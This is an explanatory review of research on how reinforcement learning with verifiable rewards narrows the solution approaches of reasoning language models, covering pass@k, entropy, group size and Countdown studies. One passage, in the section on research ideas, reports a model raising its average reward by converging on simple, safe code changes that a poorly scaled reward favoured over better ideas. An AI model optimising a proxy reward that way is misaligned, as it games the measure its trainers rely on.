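When the model has one common mistake, training takes it almost exactly from the first state to the second. Updates on failures directly reduce the probability of that mistake, and both correct approaches gain probability. If there are many rare mistakes instead, the model seldom makes any particular one, so these updates have little effect. Training then has to improve the success rate by raising the probability of the correct approaches, and most of the increase goes to A.

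The ratio keeps growing in both cases, so "inevitable" is fair for idealised training that never ends. But real runs do end, and the growth is slow. With one common mistake, each tenfold cut in the failure rate roughly triples the ratio and takes about ten times as long as the cut before it.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens this slowdown by changing the factor $1-q$ to $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. The rate is then 0.245 in the first state and 0.233 in the second, so it barely falls. For a single problem, the division does not change the ratio reached at a given success rate, but the model reaches that success rate sooner. Finite groups restore some of the slowdown, because a group whose rollouts are all correct produces no update. At a success rate of 99%, this happens in about 92% of groups of eight.

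Lochab and colleagues derive the same law for GRPO and say the drift accelerates, which would be true only if the advantage of a correct answer stayed fixed. Their simulation, with 20 options of which three are correct, still shows substantial collapse within 300 steps. When the correct options started in the ratio 4:2:1, or even 1.5:1.2:1, the one that started most likely came to dominate in all five runs. The entropy among correct options ended at about 16% and 32% of its maximum respectively, so the dominant option had roughly nine tenths or more of the correct probability. When the three started equal, one still came to dominate in every run, but which one varied. The equation predicts no drift between equal options, so random differences in the first few samples must have put one ahead, and the drift then widened its lead.

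Sinha and colleagues also state that their result holds regardless of entropy bonuses or penalties for drifting from a reference model. This claim is too strong, because either addition changes the objective. Lochab and colleagues prove that with a small enough entropy bonus, the best policy spreads its probability evenly over all correct answers, though training may not find that policy.

A more basic limitation is that the analysis gives every approach its own score, whereas a neural network does not. Subtraction and block counting may begin with the same sentences and use the same arithmetic, so an update that reinforces one can raise or lower the probability of the other. The real effect could therefore be weaker or stronger than the equations predict.

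Measurements by Yu and colleagues suggest that the narrowing is often weaker than in the invented example, where moving from the first state to the second would leave 81% of the effective number of valid approaches. After training on 8,000 problems, every model they could assess had a smaller effective number than before, but models with three billion parameters kept 83.7% to 99.9% of it and those with seven billion kept 85.9% to 96.2%. With plain GRPO, the figures were 94.2% and 89.6% respectively. The comparison is rough because the study ran each method once on one model family, and because problems with only one usable approach cannot lose any, which raises the average.

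### What a group of rollouts misses

The equations so far describe the average update. Real updates use a small group of rollouts, which often includes no examples of a rare approach. An approach with probability 0.05 is absent from a group of eight rollouts $0.95^8$, or 66%, of the time, and from a group of sixteen 44% of the time. When it is absent, no rollout reinforces it directly, and it loses probability if the successful approaches gain more than the failed ones lose.

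An approach may lose probability even when it appears in the group. In the second state, with a group of eight and plain mean-subtracted advantages averaged over the group, B's probability falls from 0.100 to 0.092 if the group contains seven A rollouts and one wrong one. If the group contains six A rollouts, one B and one wrong one, B's probability still falls, to 0.095, because A receives six positive updates and B receives only one.

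Training reinforces a rare approach much more strongly when nothing else solves the problem, because a sole success gets a large advantage. It is most likely to suppress unusual methods on problems that the model already solves in a familiar way.

Lochab and colleagues describe the loss of an approach as irreversible once its probability is far below one over the group size. At a probability of 0.001, for example, an approach appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. The loss is irreversible in practice in their simulation, but a language model never assigns an approach exactly zero probability, and training on other problems might raise that probability again.

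Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out how the risk depends on group size. An update does harm only if the group misses the rare approach and also contains both successes and failures. If the model succeeds with probability $\mu$, and the rare correct approach accounts for $\tau$ of that, the probability of such an event in a group of $N$ is

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

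The first term is the chance that the rare approach is absent. The other two remove groups that are all correct or all wrong, which have no effect on training. Small groups are often all correct or all wrong, and large groups usually include the rare approach, so the risk is highest for medium-sized groups.

The next table shows this formula's values for an invented problem with $\mu = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.05$ beside Plyusov and colleagues' results from training Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes. The accuracies are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

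| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the rare approach | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 29% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 39% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 37% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 19% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Single-try accuracy rose steadily with group size, but pass@256 was lowest at a group size of eight, a common choice in practice. Before training, the model scored 10.9% on single-try accuracy and 70.5% on pass@256. Plyusov and colleagues also tracked a fixed set of correct traces that the original model rarely produced. Those traces lost the most probability at group sizes of eight and sixteen and the least at two.

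The match in the table is close partly because of the example chosen. With a success rate of 50%, the formula peaks at groups of five, and real training mixes problems of every difficulty. Plyusov and colleagues claim only that the general shape agrees. They explain the result for groups of two by saying that few updates mean little change, but this is incomplete, because that model had already made most of the gain in single-try accuracy.

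A simulation with 128,000 options, 10,000 of them correct, isolates the mechanism better. Total probability on correct options rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of them. Only very small and very large groups preserved most of the correct options.

However, competition between approaches cannot explain every loss of coverage. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes and accepted only one path as correct for each, so there were no alternative solutions to lose. Pass@k still fell early in training, and by the end, 256 attempts solved barely more mazes than one attempt. The model had become nearly certain of its answer to each maze, including the ones it got wrong.

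### How learning one problem can damage another

All problems share the same parameters, so an update on one problem changes the model's behaviour on the rest. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, express this with a first-order approximation. After a step of size $\eta$ on rollout $y$ for problem $x$, the log-probability of solution $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by

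$$\Delta \log \pi(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

The dot product measures how far the two traces pull the parameters in the same direction. Reinforcing $y$ raises the probability of $y'$ if the dot product is positive, which is how practice on one problem helps with another, and lowers it if the dot product is negative. A positive dot product can also be harmful when $y$ is wrong, because lowering the probability of $y$ also lowers that of a correct solution that resembles it. Nguyen and colleagues call the harmful cases negative interference.

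To look for it, they trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Calculating the dot products would have taken too much compute, so they sampled four responses to each training problem from the original model and tracked how later updates changed the probabilities of those responses. The correct ones became less likely as training went on, and each update lowered their probability more than earlier ones had. Single-try accuracy kept rising, but after about 300 of the 500 steps, pass@256 dropped below the original model's.

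Nguyen and colleagues also compared pairs of checkpoints and found that pairs with stronger interference had larger losses in pass@128. This correlation doesn't establish that interference causes the losses, because both tend to grow during training and would correlate even if neither caused the other. The probability of a specific old trace can also fall because the model now words the same solution differently.

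Their most concrete example comes from Qwen2.5-Math models, which sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on Minerva, a benchmark of science and mathematics questions. Training reinforced ordinary language, and the model shifted towards it on Minerva too, even though code had worked better there. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's single-try accuracy on Minerva still rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, but its pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%. Pass@256 did not fall for every model, as Llama-3.2-3B's rose slightly on the same benchmark, from 49.3% to 50.7%.

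According to Nguyen and colleagues, problems that the model already solves often provide most of the learning signal, and the resulting updates interfere with harder ones. Under GRPO, problems that the model always solves cannot cause this interference, because they produce no updates. The explanation is more plausible for problems that the model solves often but not always. The hardest problems are especially vulnerable because, when every rollout fails, they produce no updates to counteract the effects of updates from other problems.

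GRPO's clipping rule offers limited protection because it applies only to tokens in the current batch. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average size of changes beyond the clipping range stayed stable within training batches but grew steadily on sampled responses outside them.

### Is higher accuracy paid for with entropy?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed a simple law for the overall effect. In many training runs that did nothing to control entropy, token entropy $H$ fell sharply at the start and accuracy $R$ levelled off as it ran out. The two followed the curve

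$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each case. As entropy approaches zero, accuracy approaches a ceiling of $b-a$. With invented values of $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.9$, a fall in entropy from 0.6 to 0.1 would take accuracy from 35% to 57%, and using up the rest would add only three more points. Cui and colleagues conclude that a model trades entropy for performance and stops improving when it has none left.

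They also explain why entropy falls. For a small change $\Delta z$ in the scores of the possible next tokens, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi,\ \Delta z\big)$$

where the covariance is taken over the model's own token probabilities. Entropy falls if the update mostly raises tokens that were already likely or lowers tokens that were already unlikely. It rises if the update favours rare tokens. The two invented states show both signs: entropy over the three options rises in the first and falls from 0.64 to 0.60 in the second. In the training runs that Cui and colleagues studied, the covariance was positive most of the time, so entropy kept falling.

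Later work supports the covariance formula but not the law as a general rule. Yu and colleagues compared successive checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases and accounted for about 94% of the variance in its size. But when they compared six training objectives, the models' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. At three billion parameters, one of the most accurate models had one of the lowest entropies, while another method kept more entropy and gained less accuracy.

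A model can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. After an initial dip, entropy returned to about that level and stayed there. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of an ordinary run whose entropy had collapsed.

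Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy on seven benchmarks. If models always gained accuracy by losing entropy, all seven correlations should be strongly negative. The correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but +0.42 on AIME 2024 and +0.63 on a test of instruction following. The other four were close to zero.

These results undermine the conclusion that entropy sets a fixed budget for improvement, though they do not contradict the original curve fits, which came from runs without entropy control. Cui and colleagues' own experiments also count against that conclusion. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary in the documentation of an open-source training library, one of their methods for restraining high-covariance updates kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which it plateaued under ordinary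 GRPO. Average accuracy was also higher, at 40.6% against 38.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 52.2% against 45.8% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The constants $a$ and $b$ therefore describe a particular model trained in a particular way, and changing the method can change the performance ceiling.

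## Does training shrink the set of problems and ideas a model can reach?

Training can concentrate probability on a few approaches without putting any problem out of reach, because a model needs only one working approach to solve a problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether training also leaves a model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. They compared RLVR-trained models with the models they were trained from, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts but worse with many.

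### How the starting model catches up

Yue and colleagues ran their main mathematics tests on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They compared the original models with versions trained using GRPO and a reward for correct answers only. They sampled both at a temperature of 0.6, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. They drew 128 attempts per problem on larger benchmarks such as MATH500 and Minerva, and usually 1,024 on small competition sets such as AIME 2024.

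The starting models caught up with their trained versions after tens or hundreds of attempts, then solved more problems. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the seven-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model also solved. Tests on programming and on mathematics problems with images showed a similar pattern.

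A trained model usually has lower entropy, so its attempts might resemble each other only because its token choices are less random. To check this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the starting model's. On AMC 2023, another competition set, this required a temperature of 0.9, which raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Raising the temperature makes every token choice more random, including those in the middle of a calculation, so it cannot selectively bring back a lost approach.

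The loss also depends on how long training lasts. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the accuracy gain and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered coverage by 4.4. In a comparison of six algorithms that included the 150-step model, three produced models with a slightly higher pass@256 than the starting model on the same test problems, and all six did on MATH500. The paper's statement that starting models consistently do better at large *k* is therefore too broad.

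Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the starting model can already produce all the reasoning that the trained model uses. In their test, the starting model assigned high probability, averaged over tokens, to the trained model's responses. But the test covered only two problems, and a single unlikely but decisive step would barely lower an average over tokens. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the claim for easy problems. Training enabled a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve 29 school-level problems that it had got wrong before training when it always chose the most likely token. The original model could solve all 29 within 64 random attempts.

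In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared the quality of a model's correct responses before and after RLVR, which pass@k does not measure. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on up to eight of its own correct responses per question, which raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they fine-tuned the same model on responses from its RLVR-trained version, accuracy rose to 74.2%, almost matching the trained version's 74.8%. The trained version's responses were not noticeably longer and did not contain more words such as "wait". Kim and colleagues conclude that RLVR produced responses of a quality absent from the original model. The experiment shows that the typical correct response changed, but a sample of eight would usually miss a kind of response that the original model produced only rarely.

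### Are the late successes lucky guesses?

Many mathematics benchmarks have short numerical answers, so a model with hundreds of attempts may find the right one through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that such successes make the starting model look better than it is. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct.

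A comparison of Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, a version trained with RLVR, used an eight-billion-parameter model to judge each reasoning trace several times. Under ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up with the trained one. Under the stricter metric, which also requires sound reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less apparent on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the starting model soon found sound solutions, and it had no advantage on Minerva.

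These results depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's hardest decisions by hand and found the same pattern under lenient and strict voting rules. The judge might still be biased towards the trained model's longer and more explicit working.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about lucky guesses and read some traces themselves. They looked at school-level problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts. The starting model produced at least one trace with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For the hardest AIME 2024 problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the starting model's recovery on short-answer mathematics, but they are a poor explanation for the same pattern in code, because a guess will seldom pass a full set of tests.

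Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely on average, provided that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. The theorem treats all sound traces as one group, so the group's total probability can rise while some kinds of sound solution disappear. The equations for two correct approaches predict this effect.

### Problems gained and problems lost

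A change in pass@k is gains minus losses, so it can hide gains. Wu and colleagues counted the two separately, with up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. They describe the counts as correct solutions, but these are effectively counts of problems, because they treat all traces with the same verified answer as one and their mathematics total equals the number of problems in the six benchmarks they used.

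| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, 1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, but the losses were small compared with what it kept. This is partly because the starting models could already solve most of the problems, so there were more to lose than to gain. ProRL v2 lost 6.8% of the problems its starting model could solve and gained 5.7% of those it could not, so its overall coverage fell from about 75% to 72%.

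Kim and colleagues found that the problems most at risk were those the model could barely solve. They grouped the MATH500 questions by how many of 256 attempts succeeded before training. After training, 83% of the questions with 65 to 128 successes had moved into the highest group. Of those with one to four successes, 61% stayed in the same group and 17% dropped to zero successes.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked which problems a model became able or unable to solve during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and tested it on 976 others. Before training, the model solved 711 of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts. After two passes, it could also solve 70 of the remaining 265. At the end of training, it could solve only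 38 of those 265 and could no longer solve 152 of the original 711.

Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts may fail all of the next 256. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculated how often chance alone would put all the successes in the later of two batches. With one success in total the probability is 50%, and with five it is 3%. Only three of the 38 gains had five or more successes after training, whereas 32 of the 152 losses had five or more before it. Among so many problems, chance could produce three such gains, but it would not produce 32 such losses.

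The model also solved 68 of the 265 problems at two consecutive checkpoints, but this is weaker evidence of real gains than it appears. If the model has a constant 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the problem has a 37% chance of going unsolved in the first batch and then a 40% chance of being solved in both of the next two, without any learning. This run best supports the conclusion that losses were real and outnumbered gains, but the size of the real gain remains uncertain.

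### Why further training costs coverage

Chen, Zheng and colleagues explain the losses by how quickly pass@k saturates. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k at the rate

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k = 256$, this rate is 256 when $p$ is zero and about $4\times10^{-13}$ when $p$ is 1/8. So once one rollout in eight succeeds, further training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, though it can still narrow the model's behaviour and hurt its performance on other problems. The paper calls this overtraining. Average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

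In a further experiment, they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on both benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate.

Reinforcement learning therefore need not reduce coverage. It is less clear that the model learned new solutions in this experiment, because groups with eight failures contain no correct rollout to reinforce. The updates could only make the sampled wrong attempts less likely, which left more probability for everything else. Ordinary GRPO would have skipped these groups. The model may still be able to solve these problems, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will often fail eight times in a row but almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts.

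### Does prolonged training extend a model's reach?

ProRL argues that earlier experiments stopped too soon and that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. Its method adds several measures to preserve exploration, including periodic resets of the reference model. Wen and colleagues note that ProRL reported new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

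Wu and colleagues' counts give the claim limited support. ProRL v2 gained 48 problems, 39 of them outside mathematics. The clearest gains were on puzzles such as colouring the points of a graph. The starting model rarely solved these at first but solved steadily more of them when given more attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that training combined skills the model already had or taught it the required answer format. On AIME 2024, however, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems within 8,192 attempts, and ProRL solved 25.

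The token limit complicates these comparisons, because a model that runs out of tokens gets no credit for what it might have solved. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their starting models, using eight attempts per problem. Yang divided each gain in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

- *Finishing* is the gain from answering more often before the tokens run out.
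- *Reliability* is the gain from being right more often once the model finishes.
- *Reach* is the gain on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the corresponding loss in the other direction.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. For ProRL v2, tested on physics at its training limit, the whole gain came from finishing answers. When Yang gave the starting models up to 64,000 tokens, they closed most of the gap that came from unfinished answers. Yang also resampled or read the solutions to 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only about five of these successes held up. Eight attempts are too few to establish that a model cannot solve a problem, so the small figure for reach, if anything, overstates what reinforcement learning added. But reach is a net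 figure, so it could include larger gains and losses that cancel out.

Two evaluations of AceReason-Nemotron produced conflicting results. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers found statistically significant improvements in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting advantage on programming problems. In Wu and colleagues' broader test, the seven-billion-parameter version lost the ability to solve two problems for every one it became able to solve. The evaluations used different tasks and numbers of attempts, so both results may be right.

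Other work describes conditions under which reach might grow. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning mostly made a model carry out its steps more reliably. But in a simplified synthetic task, coverage grew when each step had fewer possible actions, and larger and more varied training data increased the gain. *KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning enabled a search agent to solve tasks beyond its starting model's capabilities. The paper sorted training questions by the results of only 16 attempts, so some questions it classed as unsolved may have been solvable with more attempts.

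### Do the traces themselves become less varied?

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, measured the variety of traces as well as their answers. They sampled 256 traces per problem, compared their text by overlapping sequences of characters, and grouped similar ones into clusters. The table gives the average number of clusters per problem for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

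| Model | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong | AMC 2023, correct | AMC 2023, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 | 88.2 | 15.1 | 52.3 |
| Base model after RL | 3.3 | 46.1 | 8.0 | 21.0 |
| Base model after SFT | 22.2 | 82.2 | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| After SFT, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 | 16.8 | 7.6 |

Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the variety of wrong traces, which is mostly desirable. It usually reduced the variety of correct traces too, even though it made correct answers more common. For a seven-billion-parameter base model on a programming benchmark, the number of clusters of correct traces fell from 23.6 to 5.8 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on traces from a stronger model increased the variety of correct traces.

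The paper says that reinforcement learning consistently reduces the number of correct clusters, but AIME 2024 is an exception for the model that had already gone through SFT. The final model in that case is a ProRL model, so prolonged training kept the variety of correct traces on AIME 2024 but reduced it on the other competition.

Matsutani and colleagues also grouped individual sentences by meaning and built a graph with each group as a point and links showing which groups followed which. They ranked the groups by how often the traces visited them. After reinforcement learning, visits fell off about 2.5 times as steeply down the ranking as before, so they were concentrated in fewer groups. After SFT, visits fell off about a third as steeply as before.

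This measures approaches more directly than pass@k does, but still indirectly. Rewording a solution can put it in a new cluster, and two different methods described in similar language can end up in the same one. A model that adopts a standard layout for its answers would appear to lose variety even if it kept all its methods.

### What happens when the outputs are research ideas

Open-ended research gives a model more room for variety than a problem with one right answer. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B to propose improvements to the code for training a small language model. An automated system turned each proposal into code and ran it. The reward was one divided by the small model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, or zero if the proposal failed to run.

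Before training, 51 of 128 sampled ideas were either to replace one type of normalisation layer with another or to average the model's weights over successive checkpoints. That number rose to 119 of 128 by epoch 68. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each batch fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

The reward probably encouraged this result. The unmodified code has a loss of 3.255, so an idea that leaves the loss unchanged earns about 0.31. The best solution that Si and colleagues found, in a separate search with a stronger model, had a loss of 3.141 and would earn about 0.32. An excellent idea therefore earns barely more than a harmless one, while an idea that breaks the code earns nothing. A model can therefore raise its average reward mainly by proposing simple changes that run. Training on a single prompt may also have sped up the collapse, because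 the model had no other problems that required different ideas.

The reasoning traces became shorter while the ideas stayed about the same length. Early in training, proposals with longer traces more often failed to run, and Si and colleagues suspect that more thinking led to more complicated ideas. In a second task, where the model proposed changes to a reinforcement learning algorithm, average reward again rose and traces again became shorter, but the best reward did not rise.

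Training can therefore narrow a model's range without lengthening its responses. In Wu and colleagues' measurements on mathematics, answer entropy, which falls as a model's answers become more alike, roughly halved in ProRL while its average response shortened from 10,422 to 6,479 tokens. In DAPO-32B, answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61 while responses grew from 1,426 to 4,989 tokens and token entropy rose. Part of the fall in answer entropy reflects higher accuracy.

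### What pass@k can and cannot show about breadth

Because pass@k ignores the method used, it can miss a loss of breadth, and it can also fall when breadth hasn't changed. Suppose a model solves a problem by two methods, each on 5% of its attempts, and training raises one to 90% and eliminates the other. Pass@256 stays at almost 100%, although the model has lost one of its two methods. Now suppose that only one method works, and training lowers its probability from 2% to 0.1%. Pass@256 drops from 99% to 23%, although the number of methods the model can use is the same.

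A fall in pass@k shows that a model has become less likely to solve some problems within *k* attempts. Possible causes include the loss of a rare approach, interference between problems, and growing certainty about a wrong answer, as in the mazes that had only one acceptable path. Failure in all 256 attempts also does not prove that a problem is out of reach, since a larger sample might include a success.

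Stable or rising pass@k is almost no evidence that a model has kept its breadth on problems it solves easily. To measure that breadth, researchers have to sort correct solutions by method, or use tasks such as Countdown, where a program can list the possible solutions and check which ones the model finds.

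## At what point in a trace are the alternatives lost?

A model can lose an approach by no longer starting it or by starting it and failing to finish. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) distinguished between these using Countdown, the number puzzle from the experiments on checking. They conclude that training mostly stops the model from starting alternatives that it could still complete. Their evidence supports this for short puzzles, with some reservations, and less strongly for ordinary mathematics.

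### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

One of the puzzles is to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, using each number once. There are 24 ways to order the numbers, 64 combinations of operators to put between them and five ways to place the brackets, which makes 7,680 expressions. That is few enough for a program to try them all, keep the ones that equal 24 and merge those that differ only in the order of an addition or multiplication. Solution coverage is the share of these solutions that a model finds in a given number of attempts.

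Zhou and Li group the solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operator in the final answer. The solutions 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 share the opening "4 ×", while 7 × (9 − 5) − 4 has the opening "7 ×". For a puzzle $x$ and an opening $b$,

$$\pi(\text{solve via } b \mid x) = \pi(b \mid x)\;\pi(\text{valid completion} \mid x, b)$$

They call the first factor access and the second execution. If a model chooses "4 ×" on 1% of attempts and completes 20% of those, it solves the puzzle that way once in 500 attempts on average. A sample of 320 attempts would have a 47% chance of including at least one such solution.

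### What the two training runs lost

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and tested it on 150 new puzzles of three or four numbers. They also took public checkpoints from someone else's GRPO run, which started from the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and tested them on 135 puzzles. Each figure below comes from 320 attempts per puzzle.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
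|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, pass@1 rose from 0.051 to 0.285 while solution coverage fell by two thirds. The paper's text describes the rise in pass@1 as more than fiftyfold, but its figures show less than a sixfold rise. Coverage was only 0.097 before training because fewer than 3% of the model's outputs had a valid format. It peaked after the model had learned the format, then fell to slightly above its starting value.

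The PPO model solved 91 puzzles at step 50. At step 275, it solved 58 of those and no others. Average coverage on those 58 fell from 0.564 to 0.286. This drop is the clearest evidence of narrowing in the run, because the model could still solve all 58.

The other 33 puzzles account for just over half of the overall fall in coverage, and they are harder to interpret. At step 275 the model gave no readable answer to any of them in 320 attempts per puzzle, and it still solved none of them with 2,048 attempts per puzzle. The token limit may be responsible, since training allowed 1,024 tokens per attempt and the tests allowed 256. Across all 150 puzzles, only 29% of attempts at step 275 produced a readable answer, but about 98% of those answers were correct. A model that kept searching until it found a solution or ran out of tokens would produce this pattern.

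Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. Zhou and Li took failed traces on the 33 puzzles and let the model continue from a point where it could try again. Without any arithmetic hint, it reached a valid solution 11.7% of the time. The GRPO tests allowed 1,024 tokens, and at least 90% of attempts had a valid format at both checkpoints. Coverage still fell by 43%, so the token limit is unlikely to explain all of the narrowing.

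The PPO model was also weak at the task. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on Countdown. Within 32 attempts, these models solved all the three-number test puzzles and 94% to 98% of the four-number ones. The researchers gave each type of solution roughly equal weight in the training data, because the usual way of generating puzzles heavily favours addition and subtraction. Zhou and Li followed a standard recipe, so their training puzzles may well have had this imbalance. At comparable points in the PPO traces, the probability of division fell from 9.4% to 2.5% and the probability of subtraction rose from 8.8% to 15.6%. Part of the narrowing may therefore be a reasonable adaptation to the training puzzles.

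Park and colleagues also removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C, including its four-number extensions, and their 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns correctly. So reinforcement learning can widen the range of solution types a model uses across puzzles. Park and colleagues did not measure how many solutions to the same puzzle their models kept, so this result does not contradict the fall in coverage.

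### Can the model still finish what it no longer starts?

Zhou and Li first looked at where in a solution the probability had fallen. They took 1,530 valid solutions written by a program and calculated the PPO model's probability of producing each token, given the ones before it, at training steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, log-probability fell by an average of 4.50 nats per token before the first operator, equivalent to dividing a token's probability by about 90. From the operator onward it fell by 0.28 nats, equivalent to dividing by about 1.3, so the fall in log-probability was 16 times larger before the first operator. In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71 nats, a ratio of 11.

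The per-token ratios overstate the contrast, because more tokens come after the first operator than before it. In the PPO run, the total falls were 8.5 nats before the operator and 3.1 after it. The largest single fall came three tokens before the operator. Zhou and Li identify this token as the number that selects the opening, but in about three quarters of the solutions it was also the first token of the program's text, so the fall could be partly due to a change in how the model usually begins a line.

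In a second test, Zhou and Li gave the step-275 model a neutral restatement of the puzzle followed by an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", and counted how often it reached a valid solution with that opening. Supplying the opening raised the rate from 0.018 to 0.212. In the GRPO run, it raised the rate from 0.104 to 0.188, although the rate of valid solutions of any kind fell from 0.434 to 0.354.

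Supplying an opening is bound to help if the model rarely chooses it, so comparing the model's success rate with chance is more informative. Once the opening is fixed, about 7% of the possible continuations reach the target, while the PPO model reached it 21% of the time. On 82 four-number puzzles, it succeeded only 4.9% of the time, against 1.3% by chance, so most of its successes came from puzzles where only two numbers remained to be placed.

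The third test compared completion from the same supplied openings at steps 50 and 275. On 359 openings from 139 puzzles, completion improved by 10.7 percentage points, while the model's own choices became more concentrated on the openings it chose most often. Zhou and Li attributed 65.5% of the gain in the overall solve rate to better completion and 34.5% to shifts between openings.

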